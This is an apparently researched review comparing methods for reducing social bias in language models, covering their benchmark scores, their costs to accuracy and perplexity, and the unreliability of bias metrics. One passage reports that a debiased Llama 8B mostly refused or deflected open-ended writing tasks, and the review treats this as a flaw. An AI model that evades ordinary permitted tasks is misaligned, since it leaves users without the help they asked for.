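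In Meade and colleagues' study, CDA changed every StereoSet score by less than two points, and for GPT-2 it slightly worsened the gender and religion scores. Self-Debias was the only method that improved all six StereoSet scores in the table, and it also improved the six corresponding CrowS-Pairs scores. Meade and colleagues call it the strongest method, but "most consistent" would be more accurate, since INLP and SentenceDebias sometimes reduced scores more but were erratic. For example, INLP lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for gender from 57.3 to 51.2 but raised its score for race from 62.3 to 68.0.

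CDA's results also varied by benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, it lowered GPT-2's score for religion from 62.9 to 51.4, close to the ideal of 50, but it did not improve the model's religion score on StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so the drop amounts to 12 pairs. On SEAT, where zero is ideal, CDA raised GPT-2's average score for gender from 0.11 to 0.48 but lowered its score for race from 0.45 to 0.14.

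### The cost in general ability

SentenceDebias had the best StereoSet scores for GPT-2 in all three categories, but its gender version raised the model's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5. INLP raised it to 42.5, dropout to 37.4, CDA to 35.3 and Self-Debias to 31.9. Some of SentenceDebias's apparent success may therefore come from damage to the model.

CDA slightly improved BERT's ability to predict text. Meade and colleagues suggest that the extra training on Wikipedia helped, since the test text also comes from Wikipedia. But GPT-2 also had extra training on Wikipedia and became worse at predicting text, so the extra training can't be the whole explanation.

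Debiasing hurt performance less on tasks for which the models received further training. On GLUE, CDA lowered BERT's average by 0.2 points and raised GPT-2's by 1.2. Meade and colleagues think this further training lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing removed.

Webster and colleagues tested whether debiased BERT models relearn gender bias when trained on sentence similarity. The gender correlation grew during training, but it stayed lower in the models treated with CDA or dropout than in the original. Dropout lowered accuracy on coreference from 0.93 to 0.88, whereas CDA lowered it to 0.92. When the researchers froze most of BERT's layers during training on sentence similarity, accuracy fell in the dropout model but not in the CDA model.

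Chen and colleagues tested whether debiasing preserves BERT's predictions on true statements about groups, such as one about a mother giving birth, which perplexity and GLUE don't measure. For gender, the original prediction stayed the same 87.5% of the time with dropout, 75% with CDA, 69% with Self-Debias and 67% with INLP. Dropout's stereotype score was no better than the untreated model's, so it did well on this test partly because it changed the model little.

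Chen and colleagues' method, Fairness Stamp, kept 96% of the predictions and had a stereotype score of 51.2. It finds the layer that contributes most to particular biased statements and adds a small network there. The network is trained to make each biased statement as likely as its counterpart, with a penalty for changing other predictions. The comparison suggests that targeting particular statements preserves more knowledge than treating groups as interchangeable, though Chen and colleagues designed both the method and the test of factual knowledge.

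### Training a fraction of the parameters

Fine-tuning a whole model on swapped text takes a lot of memory, and Xie and Lukasiewicz looked for cheaper ways to do it. They froze the original weights of BERT and GPT-2 and trained one of three additions:

- An adapter is a small network inserted in each layer. It compresses the layer's 768 numbers per token to 16, expands them again and adds the result to the original.
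- Prefix tuning adds 16 trainable vectors to the attention mechanism in every layer, as if the text began with 16 extra tokens.
- Prompt tuning adds 16 trainable vectors only at the input.

The adapters have 304,320 trainable parameters, less than 0.3% of either model's total, and prompt tuning has 12,288. Training for each method ran for two epochs on a fifth of an augmented Wikipedia, using one graphics card with 24GB of memory.

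Sentences about race or religion can mention more than one group. If the program replaced each mention independently, a sentence about Christians and Jews could end up with Muslims in both places, or two mentions of Christians could become different groups. Xie and Lukasiewicz therefore reassigned all the groups in a sentence at once and added two such versions of each sentence.

Adapters reduced gender bias the most, and in BERT they did at least as well as full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter. Full fine-tuning gave BERT an average CrowS-Pairs score of 56.1, but the standard deviation over five training runs was 2.2 points, larger than the improvement. Adapters gave an average of 51.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Prompt tuning left BERT's CrowS-Pairs score almost unchanged but worked better on GPT-2.

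Training small additions also damaged the models less than full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning raised GPT-2's perplexity from 29.7 to 81.8, while prefix tuning raised it to 31.4 and prompt tuning to 30.6. However, Meade and colleagues found that CDA on all of GPT-2's parameters raised perplexity by only about 5 points, so the increase to 81.8 is probably due to the training settings. Xie and Lukasiewicz also tested the models' recall of facts, which the small additions reduced by at most 6.8%.

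On race and religion, training on swapped text was less effective, and methods that correct a finished model did better overall. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute this to the limits of CDA. Their main comparison lacks adapters trained on ordinary Wikipedia, so it's unclear how much of the improvement on gender came from the swaps.

### Training compared with self-revision

Raj and colleagues adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, a person notices a stereotype and then imagines in detail someone who contradicts it. A language model wrote corrections of this kind for thousands of biased statements. For example, it answered a claim that non-binary people can't lead by describing a respected non-binary executive.

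The researchers then used the techniques in three ways. They fine-tuned models on the corrections, put instructions for a technique before a question, and told a model to apply the technique to an answer it had already given.

Fine-tuning alone achieved very little. Of the 18 confidence intervals for its effect on three models, 15 include zero, two show an improvement, and one shows a deterioration. Revision cut the average distance from the ideal score by about half on the smallest model and by more on the others. Adding fine-tuning to revision reduced that distance further on the smallest model, from 7.7 to 6.3, but increased it from 1.7 to 2.6 on Qwen and from 4.0 to 5.2 on Llama 70B.

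Raj and colleagues also tested eleven existing methods and ranked every method on each benchmark. Revision with and without fine-tuning had the top two average ranks on all three models. Six of the existing methods involve training. On Llama 8B, the best of these six averaged a distance of 12.0 from the ideal, while an earlier prompting method did better at 10.6. That prompting method is also called Self-Debias, but it is different from the one in Meade and colleagues' study. Three of the six trained methods left the model further from the ideal than it was untreated. One overcorrected so much that the model preferred the less stereotyped sentence in over 90% of CrowS-Pairs. On Qwen, the best trained method did better than the same prompting method, at 2.7 against 3.6.

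These results don't rule out that better training would be more effective. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only 480 examples, and their eleven methods didn't include ordinary CDA. One of the trained methods comes from information retrieval research on a different kind of bias.

Revision did not reduce accuracy on commonsense and school science questions. Qwen had an average bias of about 2 points and 90% accuracy. Two of the existing methods achieved low bias only with a large loss of accuracy. The five psychological techniques performed about equally well, so the choice of technique may matter less than the instruction to look for a stereotype and reconsider.

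The researchers took training examples only from gender and measured the effect on categories left out of training, such as age and religion. Bias in those categories fell by up to 14.8%, according to the abstract. The figure in the introduction is 14.8 percentage points, which would be a much larger improvement.

The gains were less convincing in open-ended writing. Another language model rated 50 of Llama 8B's completions for harm on a scale from 0 to 6. Fine-tuning plus revision, the combination that did best on this model's benchmarks, lowered the average from 0.96 to 0.10. But the rating for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, meaning the model mostly avoided the task. With revision alone, the deflection rating was only 0.34, but harm fell only to 0.76.

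In a larger test with 6,000 completions, revision barely changed the share that portrayed people negatively (10.7% before and 10.3% after). The share fell from 20.9% to 13.1% when the prompt was about how others regarded someone, but rose from 0.5% to 7.5% when the prompt was about work. The instruction to revise may introduce stereotypes into otherwise neutral sentences. Revision also increases the time per answer from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds on Llama 8B.

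### Teaching a model to revise

A model that revises its answers can also become less accurate. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a third method with that name, asked ordinary models to correct their own answers on six fairness tests and two reasoning tests. The average score of Qwen3-8B fell from 77.5 to 64.0, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 52.3 to 42.8.

Feng and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy on BBQ fell from 69.8% to 50.2% after revision, whereas Raj and colleagues found less bias after revision in the same model. These findings may both be correct, because Raj and colleagues used BBQ's bias score, which can improve if a model's wrong answers stop favouring the stereotype. The prompts must have mattered too, because revision lowered Llama's accuracy on difficult science questions by 6.7 points in Feng and colleagues' experiment but did not lower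 it in Raj and colleagues' experiment.

Feng and colleagues trained a model to revise biased answers. They took 10,000 questions from BBQ and had GPT-4o write fair reasoning for each. They trained Qwen3-8B to produce this reasoning both directly after the question and after a biased answer with an instruction to correct it. Later stages added preference training, including one that compared fair and biased reasoning only from the point where they diverge.

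To check whether the correction examples mattered, the researchers trained a control model on the direct answers alone. These are the averages over the eight tests:

| Model | Direct answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned on direct answers | 78.3 | 44.2 |
| Also fine-tuned on corrections | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| After all stages | 81.7 | 82.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved direct answers by less than a point and made self-correction much worse. On BBQ, the fine-tuned control's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 24.3% when it had to revise its answers. It had been trained only on fair answers, with no examples of corrections, so an instruction to correct an answer may have pushed it towards changing ones that were already right. Training on corrections prevented this. Almost all of the finished model's improvement came from training rather than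 revision, which adds only 0.4 points and requires generating a second answer.

Raj and colleagues found almost no benefit from training alone. Feng and colleagues used far more examples and took them from BBQ, one of the benchmarks in the average, so their model was already familiar with that test. They also report similar success with Llama 3.1 8B, but nearly all of its scores for the first stages of training match Qwen's to the last digit, so those scores probably don't come from a separate experiment.

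### Whether the measures can support the rankings

Meade and colleagues ranked methods only by intrinsic measures, assuming that a better score means better behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*) tested this assumption for word vectors. They varied the bias in the vectors by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, and by moving vectors closer together or further apart after training. For each set of vectors, they calculated a WEAT score, trained a system that used the vectors, and measured how much its errors differed between groups.

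Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues repeated this for hundreds of models, covering coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. The two kinds of bias had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most. The researchers advise testing the application directly. They used older word vectors and argue that more complicated models are unlikely to behave better, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

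*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) replies that the intrinsic and extrinsic measures had not been testing the same bias. When the words for WEAT came from the application's own test, WEAT scores had a moderate to high correlation with bias on WinoBias, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech. Even on WinoBias, vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 10 F1 points, so WEAT is a rough indicator of bias for that one task and can't replace testing the task itself.

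*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that correlations between intrinsic measures and task bias can depend on the dataset. Earlier work on language models had reported a strong link between an intrinsic measure and bias on a task, using the same text for both. Calculating the intrinsic measure on WinoBias sentences instead removed the link ($r^2=0.025$). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that association scores were not a reliable predictor of biased decisions. Similarly, distilled GPT-2's completions became more balanced, but its internal associations did not.

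Some of the test items are also faulty. Meade and colleagues cite a 2021 inventory of problems in fairness benchmarks by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, and warn against drawing firm conclusions from these benchmarks alone. The audit that accepted only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items casts serious doubt on any ranking in which a few pairs separate the methods.

Meade and colleagues add that these benchmarks can reveal bias but can't establish its absence. SEAT, for example, detected no significant gender bias in untreated GPT-2, though StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both did. So although CDA appeared to worsen GPT-2's bias on SEAT, the baseline for that comparison may be wrong.

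Testing models' behaviour avoids some of these problems but doesn't produce a single ranking either. When Webster and colleagues tested the same BERT model on three tasks, one favoured dropout, one favoured CDA and one favoured neither. Fine-tuning plus revision ranked first on Raj and colleagues' benchmarks for Llama 8B, but the resulting model's open-ended answers were mostly evasive. A developer choosing a method for a medical chatbot would learn more from comparing the chatbot's answers to a few hundred matched medical questions, with and without each method, than from any of these average ranks.
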